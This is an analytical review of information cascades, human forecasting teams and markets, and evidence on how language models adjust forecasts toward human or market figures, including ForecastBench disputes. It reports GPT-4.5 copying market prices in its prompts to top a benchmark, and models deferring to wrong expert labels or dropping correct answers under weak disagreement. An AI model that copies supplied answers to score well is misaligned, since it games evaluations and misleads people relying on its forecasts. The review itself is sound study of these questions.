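Much more information can disappear when people see only each other's choices. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this can happen even if everyone reasons perfectly. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year.

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and people take turns to bet on it at even odds. Each person has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and can see the earlier bets but not the clues behind them. Ann's clue points to yes, so she bets yes. Bob's clue also points to yes, and he does the same. (If his clue had pointed to no, it would have cancelled Ann's, and he would have tossed a coin.)

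Carol's clue points to no. She knows that Ann had a yes clue and that Bob probably did, which together put the chance of yes at 75%. Her own clue lowers it to 57%, so she still bets yes. Dan realises that Carol would have bet yes whatever her clue was, so he learns nothing from her bet. He is therefore in the same position as Carol, and he also bets yes regardless of his clue. Everyone after him does the same, in what is called an information cascade, so a thousand people can end up making the same bet based on two clues.

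Suppose people bet in turn, each seeing the earlier bets and holding a private clue that is right 70% of the time. The crowd settles on the correct bet only 75% of the time, although its combined clues would make the answer almost certain. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) had people guess in turn which of two urns the experimenters were drawing from. Cascades, in which people follow earlier guesses instead of their own clues, formed in most of the rounds where they were possible.

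Forecasters can learn much more about one another's clues from reported probabilities than from bets. Suppose Ann and Bob have clues pointing to yes, while Carol, Dan and Eve have clues pointing to no. Each reports a probability of yes after seeing the earlier reports, and in turn they say 70%, 84%, 70%, 50% and 30%. Dan and Eve can infer Carol's clue because her forecast is lower than Bob's, but they couldn't have inferred it from her bet. Eve's 30% is the correct forecast given all five clues.

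The later review *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that cascades do not form when any small change in belief leads to a small change in what people do. They can still form when people choose from a continuous range of answers. In Banerjee's model, people can choose any number from 0 to 1 but earn money only if they choose exactly the right one, so they have a reason to copy someone else's number but no reason to adjust it slightly. The Brier score does reward small adjustments, and rounding forecasts to whole percentages does little harm. If each clue is right 70% of the time, people would stop revealing their clues only once the forecast would stay above 99.5% or below 0.5% even after a contrary clue.

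However, the average of these five reports is 61%, about twice the correct forecast, because Ann's clue has influenced all five and Eve's has influenced only one. If the five had not seen each other's forecasts, they would have said 70%, 70%, 30%, 30% and 30%, which average 46%. So a simple average can be less accurate when forecasters have seen each other's forecasts than when they haven't, even if they use those forecasts perfectly.

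### Teams, markets and Delphi

Some of the best human forecasts come from people who share their judgements. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that included Philip Tetlock, won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared two of the project's methods on 136 questions from the final season. Some forecasters worked in teams whose members could exchange information, and others traded in a prediction market where everyone could see the price.

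On the usual 0-to-1 Brier scale (the original scores halved), the teams scored 0.102 and the market 0.108 with ordinary forecasters, and 0.078 and 0.087 with superforecasters. Neither method was significantly better, and choosing better forecasters mattered more than choosing between methods. The team scores also depended on a statistical method that combined members' forecasts, giving more weight to people with better records, and then extremised the result. Every group could see other people's forecasts, so the comparison shows that people who share forecasts can still forecast very well, but it can't show whether sharing helped.

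Price changes after each trade help protect markets from the cascade described above. Traders can expect to profit only if they disagree with the current price. Suppose Ann and Bob both buy and the price rises to 84 cents, but Carol's contrary clue makes her think the contract is worth 70 cents. She can expect to profit by selling, and her sale lowers the price to reflect her clue.

In the Delphi method, a coordinator collects anonymous estimates from a panel of experts, sends back a summary, often with the experts' reasons, and asks them to revise their estimates. Becker's decentralised networks used a similar procedure without the reasons, so their 10% improvement is some evidence for this kind of approach.

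Discussion may improve estimates in ways that exchanging numbers cannot. Becker describes a 1973 experiment by Gustafson and colleagues in which written feedback did not improve on independent estimates but discussion did. He suspects the experiment was too small to detect the benefit of written feedback, which later studies did find. He also cites a 2018 study by Navajas and colleagues in which small groups that talked gave more accurate estimates than large groups of people working alone. Explicit arguments seemed to be important in that study.

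### Why sharing sometimes helps

A private first estimate does not by itself explain the good results, since the Zurich students and everyone in Becker's centralised networks gave one too. Its main benefit is that an analyst can go back to it. On the original Estimize, many users looked at the consensus first, so nobody could know what they would otherwise have forecast. Da and Huang found that errors in the early forecasts were more likely to survive into the final consensus when more of the later forecasters had looked at the consensus before forecasting.

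Forecasters can learn whether they hold separate evidence by sharing their reasons, but not by sharing only their numbers. If a colleague mentions a poll that a forecaster has already read, she can avoid counting it twice. If the colleague mentions a document she hasn't seen, she can add it to the evidence she already has.

One dominant source can also sway a whole crowd. If Ann's clue in the betting example is even slightly more reliable than everyone else's, Bob will follow her bet regardless of his own clue, and so will everyone after him, so the crowd's answer depends on her clue alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from simply following senior ones. On Estimize, users relied more on the consensus when it included forecasts by influential users, but how often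 a user's forecasts were viewed had no clear connection with that user's accuracy.

A human forecast shown to many language models is in the same position as the central person in Becker's centralised networks, but a good crowd's median is much safer in that position than a randomly chosen participant.

Incentives can keep people from following one another too closely. Estimize awards points for beating Wall Street's consensus and increases them steeply for bold forecasts that turn out right, so users gain little by staying close to the crowd. Da and Huang found that users gave their own information more weight than was best for their individual accuracy, and suggest that this overconfidence may be one reason the site's consensus beats Wall Street's. The Zurich students earned money only for being close to the truth, so they had no such reason to avoid the group's average. But a contest can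 also reward people for exaggerating their disagreement. When fewer than 15 users forecast a company's earnings, those who could see the other forecasts sometimes spread out more than the blind users did, and may have been trying to stand out.

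## How far do language models move towards a human forecast they are shown?

Language models seem to move most of the way to a human forecast when they have little recent information of their own. The evidence comes mainly from ForecastBench, whose organisers run the same models with and without a market price in the prompt. An earlier experiment tested this more directly by showing models a human forecast after they had made their own.

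### A before-and-after experiment

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading models of the time, 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. The subjects ranged from interest rates to air quality in India. Each model answered each question three times. Each time, it first gave a blind forecast as a range, such as 55% to 65%, with its reasons. The researchers then told it the median forecast of the tournament's human participants and asked it to adjust its range as it saw fit. They used the midpoint of each range as the forecast.

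| Model | Brier score of blind forecasts | Brier score of exposed forecasts | Brier score of a simple average of blind and human forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both models became more accurate after seeing the human median. They also became more confident when it fell inside their first range, narrowing their ranges on average from 17.8 points to 14.2 for GPT-4 and from 11.7 to 8.3 for Claude 2. But a simple average of the blind and human forecasts, which amounts to a w of 0.5 on every question, beat the models' own revisions, though by only 0.01 for each model. The difference was statistically significant in the researchers' tests, but those tests treated each model's 93 answers as independent evidence, although the answers concerned only 31 outcomes.

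The models revised more when they started further from the human median, with a correlation between revision size and initial distance of 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Claude 2. The revisions were therefore roughly proportional to the distance, but the correlation doesn't show what fraction of the distance the models moved. It would be 1 whether a model always moved a tenth of the way or nine-tenths.

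The accuracy scores do not settle the matter either. If a model moves the same share of the way on every question, then

exposed score = (1 − w) × blind score + w × human score − w(1 − w) × mean squared distance

where the distance is between the blind and human forecasts. The simple average has a w of 0.5, so its score gives the distance for any assumed human score. If the human median scored 0.12, the results fit a w of about 0.3 for GPT-4 and 0.4 for Claude 2. If it scored 0.15, they fit those values again, but they fit a w of 0.9 for GPT-4 and 1 for Claude 2 equally well. The simple average may have won because the models moved too little, or because they moved too far.

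The human median may not have caused all of the change. The study had no comparison group that revised its forecasts without seeing the median, so the models might have improved just by thinking again. Chance could also produce part of the correlation. A first answer that happens to be unusually high will tend to be far from the median, and the second answer will tend to be lower whatever number the model sees in between.

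The instructions may have encouraged the models to move towards the human median. In the second prompt, the researchers told them that, according to research, a single forecaster will struggle to beat a crowd's median or average, but that crowds are sometimes wrong, and asked them to balance the two risks. Moving was also sensible because neither model could search the web, so the human median reflected news that they had no other way to learn. The researchers had waited for participants to see Metaculus's community prediction and respond to it, which made the median more accurate.

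A newer test on smaller models found no such benefit. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, gave models a news item about a Metaculus question and checked whether their forecasts moved in the same direction as the human crowd's. When the prompt also included the current human forecast, agreement with the crowd's direction rose from 25% to 28% for the smallest model but fell from 35% to 31% and from 34% to 31% for the other two.

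However, these models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, which could have hidden copying. If the crowd moved from 61% to 64%, a model that copied both figures would have answered 6 each time, and the researchers would have counted this as a failure to follow the crowd. Neither experiment reports w, and published estimates of w for real forecasting questions are hard to find.

### ForecastBench with and without the price

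*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that gathers new questions automatically and scores forecasts as the outcomes become known. Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute releases a new set, currently of 500 questions. Half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms (for example, whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030). The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from published statistics (for example, whether the Philippines will record more riots than usual in a given month).

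Each question comes with a freeze value, which the organisers record when they build the set, typically ten days before forecasts are due. Only market questions offer a human forecast to copy, because their freeze value is the market price or community prediction. The freeze value for a dataset question is a relevant recent figure, such as a chess player's current rating when the question is whether that rating will rise.

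The benchmark has two main leaderboards. The baseline board tests models without tools, extra training, or the freeze values on market questions. Entrants on the tournament board receive those values and can use any method, including web searches and teams of models.

In the first round, in 2024, freeze values helped only where they contained a human forecast. With otherwise identical instructions, adding them improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Brier score on market questions from 0.133 to 0.107 but left its score on dataset questions at 0.138. The scoring at that stage also favoured copying, because Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on unresolved market questions by their distance from the latest market price. A model could therefore do well by predicting the price instead of the event.

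Dominus analysed the organisers' later paired runs, which tested ordinary models with and without the price on the same questions. Results are given on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, and the price improved the score in 29 of 30 runs. But they would have scored 70.9 if they had just repeated the price.

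We can roughly estimate w from these scores if we assume that the price is well calibrated (events priced at 30% happen 30% of the time) and that the models' blind forecasts contain no useful information that the price lacks. Under these assumptions, a forecast's Brier score is worse than the price's by the square of the distance between them, on average. The scores convert back to Brier scores of about 0.235 for forecasts made without the price, 0.102 for forecasts made with it, and 0.085 for the price itself. The blind forecasts were therefore 0.150 worse than the price, and the exposed forecasts were 0.017 worse.

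If the models moved the same share of the way (w) towards the market price on every question, then (1 − w)² equals 0.017 / 0.150, so w is 0.66. If they instead copied the price on some questions and ignored it on the rest, they copied it about 89% of the time. The average w was therefore probably between 0.66 and 0.89, compared with the usual 0.2 to 0.3 in studies of people taking advice. But the people in those studies usually had advice from one other person, whereas a market price combines the views of many traders. The people also had better first estimates than these models, which had no web access and little or no recent news.

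The figures pool models from 2024 to 2026, so they don't show whether newer models rely on the price less. They also don't cover the best systems on the tournament leaderboard, because outside teams do not submit matching forecasts made without the price. Anyone could calculate a more reliable w for the organisers' own models from the published forecasts, which include answers to the same questions with and without the price.

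Some evidence supports the assumption that the blind forecasts contained little extra information. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) compared predictions based on the price alone with predictions based on both the price and a model's forecast. Across 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, adding the model's forecast raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome by about 0.1% of its value, for instance from 60% to 60.07%. The newest models did no better than the oldest. Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems itself, also examined 17 models that ran in the first round both with and without the price. When shown the price, all 17 gave forecasts closer to it and became more accurate.

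### GPT-4.5's shortcut

In October 2025, GPT-4.5 ranked above every other model on market questions, even though several newer models had joined the benchmark. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger attributed this to GPT-4.5 copying the market prices in its prompts. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. It gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. They added that several other models also copied the prices.

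The correlation is weaker evidence of copying than the median distance of half a point. Market prices range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, so forecasts can correlate strongly with them and still differ on individual questions. If prices have a standard deviation of 35 points across questions, a correlation of 0.994 allows differences with a standard deviation of about 4 points. Since ordinary models do so badly without the price, GPT-4.5's blind forecasts would probably have been much further from it than half a point, which suggests a w close to 1.

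Copying also hides differences between models, because a weak model and a strong one get nearly the same score if both repeat the same number. Bastani and colleagues found that the best Brier score on market questions was improving by 0.015 a year on the tournament board, where models could see the market price, and by 0.036 a year on the baseline board, where they couldn't.

### When copying is the right answer

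A forecaster who knows no more than the market should report the market price. If the price is well calibrated, a model that departs from it only to seem independent will lose accuracy.

GPT-4.5 had few reasons to depart from the market price it was shown, because the organisers ran it without news or search. The traders could use everything published up to the day the price was frozen, while the model had only its training data and the prompt. Copying the price was probably the best it could do. Bastani and colleagues point out that copying the old price is a poor strategy for a model with web access, which could look up the current one.

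Even a well-informed forecaster will often end up close to the market price. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%. If the market price for a human landing on Mars by 2030 is 1%, a forecaster who has studied the subject for a week and one who has only read the price will both answer about 1%.

Questions where a model's forecast differs from the market price provide more useful evidence. If the outcomes tend to fall on the model's side, its forecasts contain information that the price lacks; otherwise, the differences are mostly noise. When a model repeats the price, a reader can't tell from its answer whether it researched the question and found nothing to add, or did no research at all. An analyst who wants a second opinion on the market would value the agreement much more if the model had done the research.

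### What would copying score?

When a benchmark supplies the price, a model's score means little unless it is compared with the score the model could have earned by copying that price. Alur and colleagues made this comparison for the 2024 results and found that the best model with access to the price scored 0.109, while the price itself scored 0.096. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) makes a similar comparison for three leading systems that had the price in their prompts. It uses questions from October and November 2025 and a scoring scale on which higher is better.

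| System | Market questions | Brier Index of the system | Brier Index of the price alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | 200 | 82.0 | 81.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100 | 79.5 | 81.4 |
| Foresight-32B | 100 | 81.0 | 81.6 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The systems may have used the price well or simply stayed near it, but there is no clear evidence that they improved on it.

Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by copying the freeze value, as a baseline for the whole tournament leaderboard. The organisers adjust for question difficulty by subtracting the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due from each forecaster's score. Submitting that price would therefore give an adjusted score of zero, which equalled 72.3 on the Brier Index in August 2026. The freeze value is about ten days older than that price and less accurate, with a Brier score of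 0.084 instead of 0.077. Copying it would have scored 70.9, and 204 of the 273 entries scored no higher than that.

The superforecaster median scored 75.6, and the latest version of Cassi, a system from Cassi AI, scored 76.6. Cassi cannot have reached this score just by copying the freeze value, and even looking up the latest price would have left it about four points short. This is the best evidence so far that an AI system can see a price and add information to it. The evidence is still fairly weak, because Dominus tested 527 forecasters, and neither Cassi nor the superforecasters convincingly beat the due-date price after a correction for that many tests.

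The superforecasters had also seen the market price, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Their median forecast still scored 0.087 on 56 market questions, better than the freeze value's 0.131, according to Vaticinus Research. Most of that advantage may reflect newer information. On almost the same questions, Dominus found that the market price's score had improved to 0.100 by the day forecasts were due.

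### The dispute over parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters, based on tests that found no statistically significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind). These results are compatible with equal accuracy but don't prove it. The institute also reported that Cassi was the first named system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. It considered this important because market questions often call for judgement about unusual events, but they are also the questions where every entrant can see a human forecast.

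Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had raised the problem of copying three months earlier. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, it argued that other entrants had probably found GPT-4.5's shortcut and might also be looking up live prices. After the parity announcement, the company complained in *Not So Fast* that the institute had left the question "entirely unexplored". It also objected to comparing the latest AI systems with forecasts people had made in July 2024.

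The complaint about copying is fair, since the announcement did not mention it, but the institute had published the GPT-4.5 figures itself nine months earlier. Dominus's later analysis makes simple copying an unlikely explanation for Cassi's result but a more plausible one for some competitors' results. One anonymous entry in the top 30 was within half a percentage point of a market price on 67% of questions, and another on 58%. Some of this agreement is inevitable because so many prices are close to 0% or 100%. The teams have also not published their prompts.

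Good Judgment also said that the superforecasters had worked "largely alone", although teamwork usually improves their forecasts. This is only partly right. According to Karger and colleagues, they had nine days, and about halfway through they could see one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss each question. But an average of only eight people answered each question, and they could not keep updating their forecasts as they normally would.

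As further evidence, Good Judgment cited a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions. An AI system only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's at one point fell below 90%. The cut happened, so the superforecasters deserve some credit, but an event that everyone considered very likely is weak evidence of who has better judgement.

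Good Judgment's other example, that professional forecasters on Metaculus were beating AI systems "by a large margin", is now out of date. Wilson reports that the professionals' lead over a team of the best bots shrank from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. This comparison uses new human forecasts each time, so it avoids the problem of the 2024 baseline.

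The institute does not seem to have replied to Good Judgment directly. When Dominus asked about the scoring, the institute answered that tournament entrants have tools, so the price on the day forecasts are due is the right standard for them. It also said it plans to retire the baseline leaderboard, where models forecast without the price. That leaderboard is the easiest place to see how well models do on their own.

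The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Fresh human forecasts would settle the argument about the 2024 baseline, but to settle the one about copying, the organisers would also need to collect forecasts from people and AI systems before showing them the price.

### Questions with no price to copy

Dataset questions provide a partial check, because their freeze values contain no human forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute says that AI systems matched superforecasters on these questions in May 2026. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecaster median on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only dataset questions. Copying the freeze value cannot explain these results, because it could only inflate the market half of the overall score.

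Some systems had already shown skill on dataset questions in late 2025. Murphy compared them with a baseline that used only the rate at which similar questions had resolved "yes". Grok 4.20, which did slightly worse than the price on market questions, beat this baseline by 4.7 points on the Brier Index. Cassi was 1.3 points ahead and Foresight-32B 2.3 points behind, but neither difference was statistically significant. A system can therefore add nothing to a market price and still forecast well on other questions, perhaps because the price is much harder to beat than a base rate.

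Success on dataset questions does not guarantee good judgement about wars or elections. The institute notes that these questions suit language models, which can quickly look up a lot of data and work out base rates. Good Judgment adds that developers can now tune their systems to the known data sources and question types, whereas the superforecasters were new to the questions in 2024. Early rankings can also be unstable. Four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecaster median on the preliminary board in March 2026, but three had fallen below it by mid-April as more questions resolved.

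## Is the movement anchoring, deference or sound updating?

Models that see a market price on ForecastBench seem to move their forecasts 66% to 89% of the way to it. They may be anchoring, in which case any number in the prompt would pull their forecasts. They may be deferring to the market, giving its price more weight than its reliability justifies. Or they may be updating soundly, because the price is good evidence and their own information is poor. All three can be partly true at once. The difference matters most when the human forecast is bad. A model that updates soundly will then move less if it has any sign that the forecast is unreliable, while an anchored or deferential model will follow it anyway.

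### What each explanation predicts

Anchoring, deference and sound updating would all move a model's forecast towards the human one on an ordinary forecasting question. A researcher can tell them apart only by changing the human forecast, its source or the model's own information.

| Change to the prompt | Anchoring | Deference | Sound updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random number replaces the human forecast, and the model knows it is random | Forecast still moves towards it | No movement | No movement |
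| The same number comes from a more prestigious source with the same known accuracy | No change | Forecast moves further | No change |
| The model learns that the source has a poor record | Little change | Little change | Forecast moves less |
| The model gets strong evidence of its own | Forecast moves less | Little change | Forecast moves less |

The word "known" in the second row matters because, when a model has no record to go on, a label such as "expert" is itself evidence of accuracy, and a sensible forecaster would respond to it. A label effect counts as deference only if it is larger than the real difference in accuracy between the sources justifies.

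### How far should a model move?

Suppose that a certain kind of event happens half the time. For one such event, a model's blind forecast is 40% and a crowd's forecast is 80%. Over a long record, 80% of the events to which the crowd gave an 80% chance have happened. The base rate gives odds of 1 to 1 and the crowd's forecast gives odds of 4 to 1, so the crowd's evidence multiplies the odds by 4. If the model and the crowd have separate evidence, the model should raise its own odds from 2 to 3 to 8 to 3, or 73%. That moves its forecast 33 of the 40 points towards the crowd's, so w is 0.82.

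Now suppose the crowd's and the model's forecasts both already reflect the same poll, which on its own would double the odds. Only the remaining factor of 2 in the crowd's forecast is new to the model, so the right forecast is 4 to 3, or 57%, and the right w falls to 0.43. If the model's forecast already reflected all the crowd's evidence, it should not move at all.

Overlap can also mean that the model should copy the crowd, if the crowd has already counted everything the model knows and has further evidence. In general, the model should multiply its odds by the crowd's, then divide by the factor for the evidence that it and the crowd share. The right w falls when the shared evidence favours the crowd's side and rises when it favours the model's.

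| Situation (the crowd's forecast is always 80%) | Blind forecast | Right exposed forecast | Right w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | 40% | 73% | 0.82 |
| Separate evidence, but only 70% of the crowd's "80%" events happen | 40% | 61% | 0.52 |
| A shared poll accounts for half the crowd's evidence | 40% | 57% | 0.43 |
| The crowd knows everything the model knows | 40% | 80% | 1 |
| Separate evidence, and the model is surer of itself | 10% | 31% | 0.30 |
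| Separate evidence on the same side | 60% | 86% | 1.29 |

The right w therefore varies widely between questions, and a high average w is not a bad sign in itself. Murphy calls the crowd's estimate the most powerful single input for ForecastBench's market questions.

### Numbers that carry no information

The cleanest test for anchoring uses a number that cannot be evidence about the answer. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median answer was 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one. Dividing this 20-point gap by the 55 points between the two numbers gives an anchor index of 0.36. If people move the same share of the way towards any number they see, the anchor index equals w.

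*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) repeated this with six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, using five similar questions about UN members. It calculated the probability that each model gave to every answer from 0% to 100%, then took the average, rather than collecting single answers. The median gap between the high and low conditions was 7.17 points, an anchor index of about 0.13. It also measured how much the anchor contributed to each answer's probability by deleting parts of the prompt in all 16 possible combinations. The measured contribution agreed with the shift in estimates for some models but not others. GPT-Neo-125M usually gave higher estimates after the high number even though the anchor's measured contribution had fallen, so the method does not clearly explain how the anchor works.

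Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. For 60 questions, they first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than a given figure, such as 2,500 for the number of fjords in Norway, and then asked for an estimate. They did this 100 times with a high figure and 100 times with a low one.

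In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) gave two Qwen and two Llama models 100 multiple-choice questions with nine numerical options each. A sentence before each question described a slot machine that stopped on one of the options. In the control version, a string of Xs replaced the number. One model in each pair was a raw text predictor, and the other had been instruction-tuned to act as an assistant.

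| Model | Anchor index |
|---|---|
| Six small open models, median (Valencia-Clavijo) | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before and after instruction tuning (Owusu and colleagues) | 0.08 and 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before and after instruction tuning (Owusu and colleagues) | 0.25 and 0.34 |
| GPT-4o (Huang and colleagues) | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Huang and colleagues) | 0.28 |

The figures for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 probably overstate anchoring. Someone who asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords may have chosen a plausible number, so moving towards it could be reasonable. Huang and colleagues also ran 40 questions with plainly irrelevant sentences, such as one about a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about a pelican's weight. These sentences clearly changed DeepSeek-R1's answers on 15% of questions, GPT-4o's on 13% and those of Qwen3, another reasoning model, on 5%. For the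 smallest models, the share was above 60%. Even these rates may be too high, because the test also counted changes away from the irrelevant number.

Language models therefore do anchor, but the effect looks too weak to account for a w of 0.66 or more. The comparison is rough because the anchoring results come from factual questions, while the forecasts were probabilities. Anchoring may also be stronger in forecasting. Owusu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Owusu and Feldman (2026), which found that confident models can resist anchors even when their own answers are wrong, while unsure models remain susceptible even when their answers are right. Models have reason to be unsure about most forecasting questions, because the answer does not exist yet.

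This finding shows that greater movement on uncertain questions isn't proof of good judgement. A model that updates soundly relies more on the crowd when it has little information, but an anchored model is also easier to move in that case.

Looking inside the models might eventually help tell these apart. Owusu and colleagues ranked the connections between parts of each network by how much they seemed to carry the slot machine's effect. They then ran the question with the Xs, keeping the activity in the top-ranked connections but replacing the rest with activity from the run with the number. If the model still favoured the correct answer as strongly as in the control run, those connections accounted for the effect. The best ranking method scored between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 would mean that almost no connections were needed to recover the whole effect. High and low anchors acted through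 nearly the same layers, which suggests that each model has a fairly general route by which a number in the prompt can weaken its preference for its own answer. If a market price affected the model by a different route, that would be evidence against anchoring, but these experiments used only meaningless numbers.

### Experts, friends and other models

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested whether a source's label changes its influence on a model's answers. They gave four models (Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1) 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets. BoolQ tests reading comprehension, StrategyQA requires several steps of reasoning, and ETHICS asks for moral judgements. Each prompt ended with a line such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO". The sources were experts, friends or other language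 models, in groups of one, three, five or nine. The members of a group always gave the same answer, which was correct on a random half of the questions.

The models followed experts much more often than they followed other language models. The table shows how often they gave a wrong answer that all nine sources had given, and their error rates when the prompt contained nobody else's answer.

| Dataset | Nine wrong experts | Nine wrong language models | No other answers |
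|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10–12% |
| StrategyQA | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4–11% |
| ETHICS | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13–38% |

On BoolQ, nine wrong language models added about 5 percentage points to the error rate, while nine wrong experts added about 25. Friends had about as much influence as language models.

In a second experiment, the prompt contained one answer from a human and the opposite answer from a language model. The four models rarely changed the answer they had given alone. On BoolQ, they changed it on about 7% of questions when the human was an expert and 4% when the human was a friend. When they did change, their new answer matched the expert's 91% of the time on BoolQ, 95% on StrategyQA and 81% on ETHICS, but matched the friend's only 28% to 40% of the time.

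These results show that labels matter, but it is less clear that the models gave experts too much weight. Every prompt was separate, so the models had no evidence that the experts were right only half the time. Real experts are usually better than that. For Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj also measured the factor by which nine opposing answers on BoolQ changed the model's odds. It was typically about 2,900 for experts, 40 for language models and 10 for friends. Bayes' rule would give the same factors for nine independent sources if each expert were right 71% of the time, each language model 60% and each friend 56%. Those accuracies are not absurd, although nine real experts would share many of their errors, and a model's raw odds tend to be too extreme.

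None of the labels in the experiment was a crowd, a market or a group of superforecasters, so the results don't show how a model would treat a human forecast. A model might give a crowd of strangers the small weight it gave "friends" or the large weight it gave "experts". If the label matters as much in forecasting as it did here, the wording of the prompt could change w substantially.

### Labels alongside a track record

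The preference for humans shrinks or reverses when the model is shown how well each source has done. In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had a GPT-4 agent combine two numerical predictions into one. The predictions came from humans, machine-learning models or unidentified sources, and the agent was shown how each source had performed in the previous round. Feng and colleagues scored each source's influence from 0 to 100 by how close the agent's final prediction was to that source's prediction.

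Labelling a source as human lowered its influence by 1.5 points compared with an unidentified source when both had large errors, and by 1.2 points when both had small ones. The machine label had no significant effect. This is the opposite of what Bajaj and Tiganj found, but the effect is tiny, and "aversion" is a strong word for it. In the small-error test, one extra unit of error in the previous round lowered a source's influence slightly more than the human label did. Feng and colleagues also conclude that the agent penalised human errors more severely, but their regression for the high-error test doesn't support this, since an extra unit of error lowered influence by 0.29 points for humans and 0.30 for machines.

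Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested eight models in 2024. They first asked the models how much they trusted human experts and algorithms with 27 tasks. Every model rated the humans higher on average, by between 5 and 31 points out of 100. They then showed the models ten past predictions from a human and ten from an algorithm, one of which was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and asked them to bet $100 on the better one. The human was better in half of the trials, but in the two tasks where the models' choices were most uneven, they chose the algorithm about 70% of the time.

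A model's statements about whom it trusts are therefore poor evidence of whom it will follow. Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with models from the GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 families. The average gap in stated trust had nearly disappeared, and the models were much better at betting on the more accurate source, with only a borderline preference for algorithms. Most experiments in this field used older models, so their effect sizes may be out of date.

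Together, the studies suggest that labels matter most when a model has no other way to judge a source, which is what we would expect if the models were updating soundly. But the studies used different tasks and models, so the track record may not be the reason for the difference in their results.

### When the model is told how accurate the source is

When a prompt states each source's accuracy, researchers can calculate the right answer and compare the model's answer with it. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) reports such a test on nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model received its own clue and the decisions of one to three advisers. In a medical task, for example, the clue was a symptom that pointed to the right diagnosis 66.7% of the time, and each adviser was also right 66.7% of the time.

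The models came close to the Bayesian answers. When the evidence justified 67%, 80% and 89% confidence in a diagnosis, their average confidence was 66%, 77% and 86% respectively. In an investment task with clues that were 70% accurate, they were up to seven percentage points too cautious.

The exception was a legal task in which clues and advisers were right only 55% of the time. There the models gave the advisers more than 1.55 times the proper weight and their own clue 0.81 times the proper weight. The researchers compare this to social pressure in humans. But the practical effect was small. If the weight multiplies the evidence on the usual logarithmic scale, 1.55 times the proper weight amounts to treating a 55% accurate adviser as about 58% accurate.

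*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger error. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told it that another language model with a stated accuracy had chosen the same answer or the opposite one. Gemma gave more weight to more accurate advisers, and it adjusted its confidence by almost the right amount when the adviser agreed. When the adviser disagreed, its confidence fell by about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify. Even when the prompt described an opposing adviser as 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, Gemma changed its answer more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. Some of those changes were random variation, but an uninformative adviser should not have caused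 more of them. GPT-4o also gave opposing advice too much weight.

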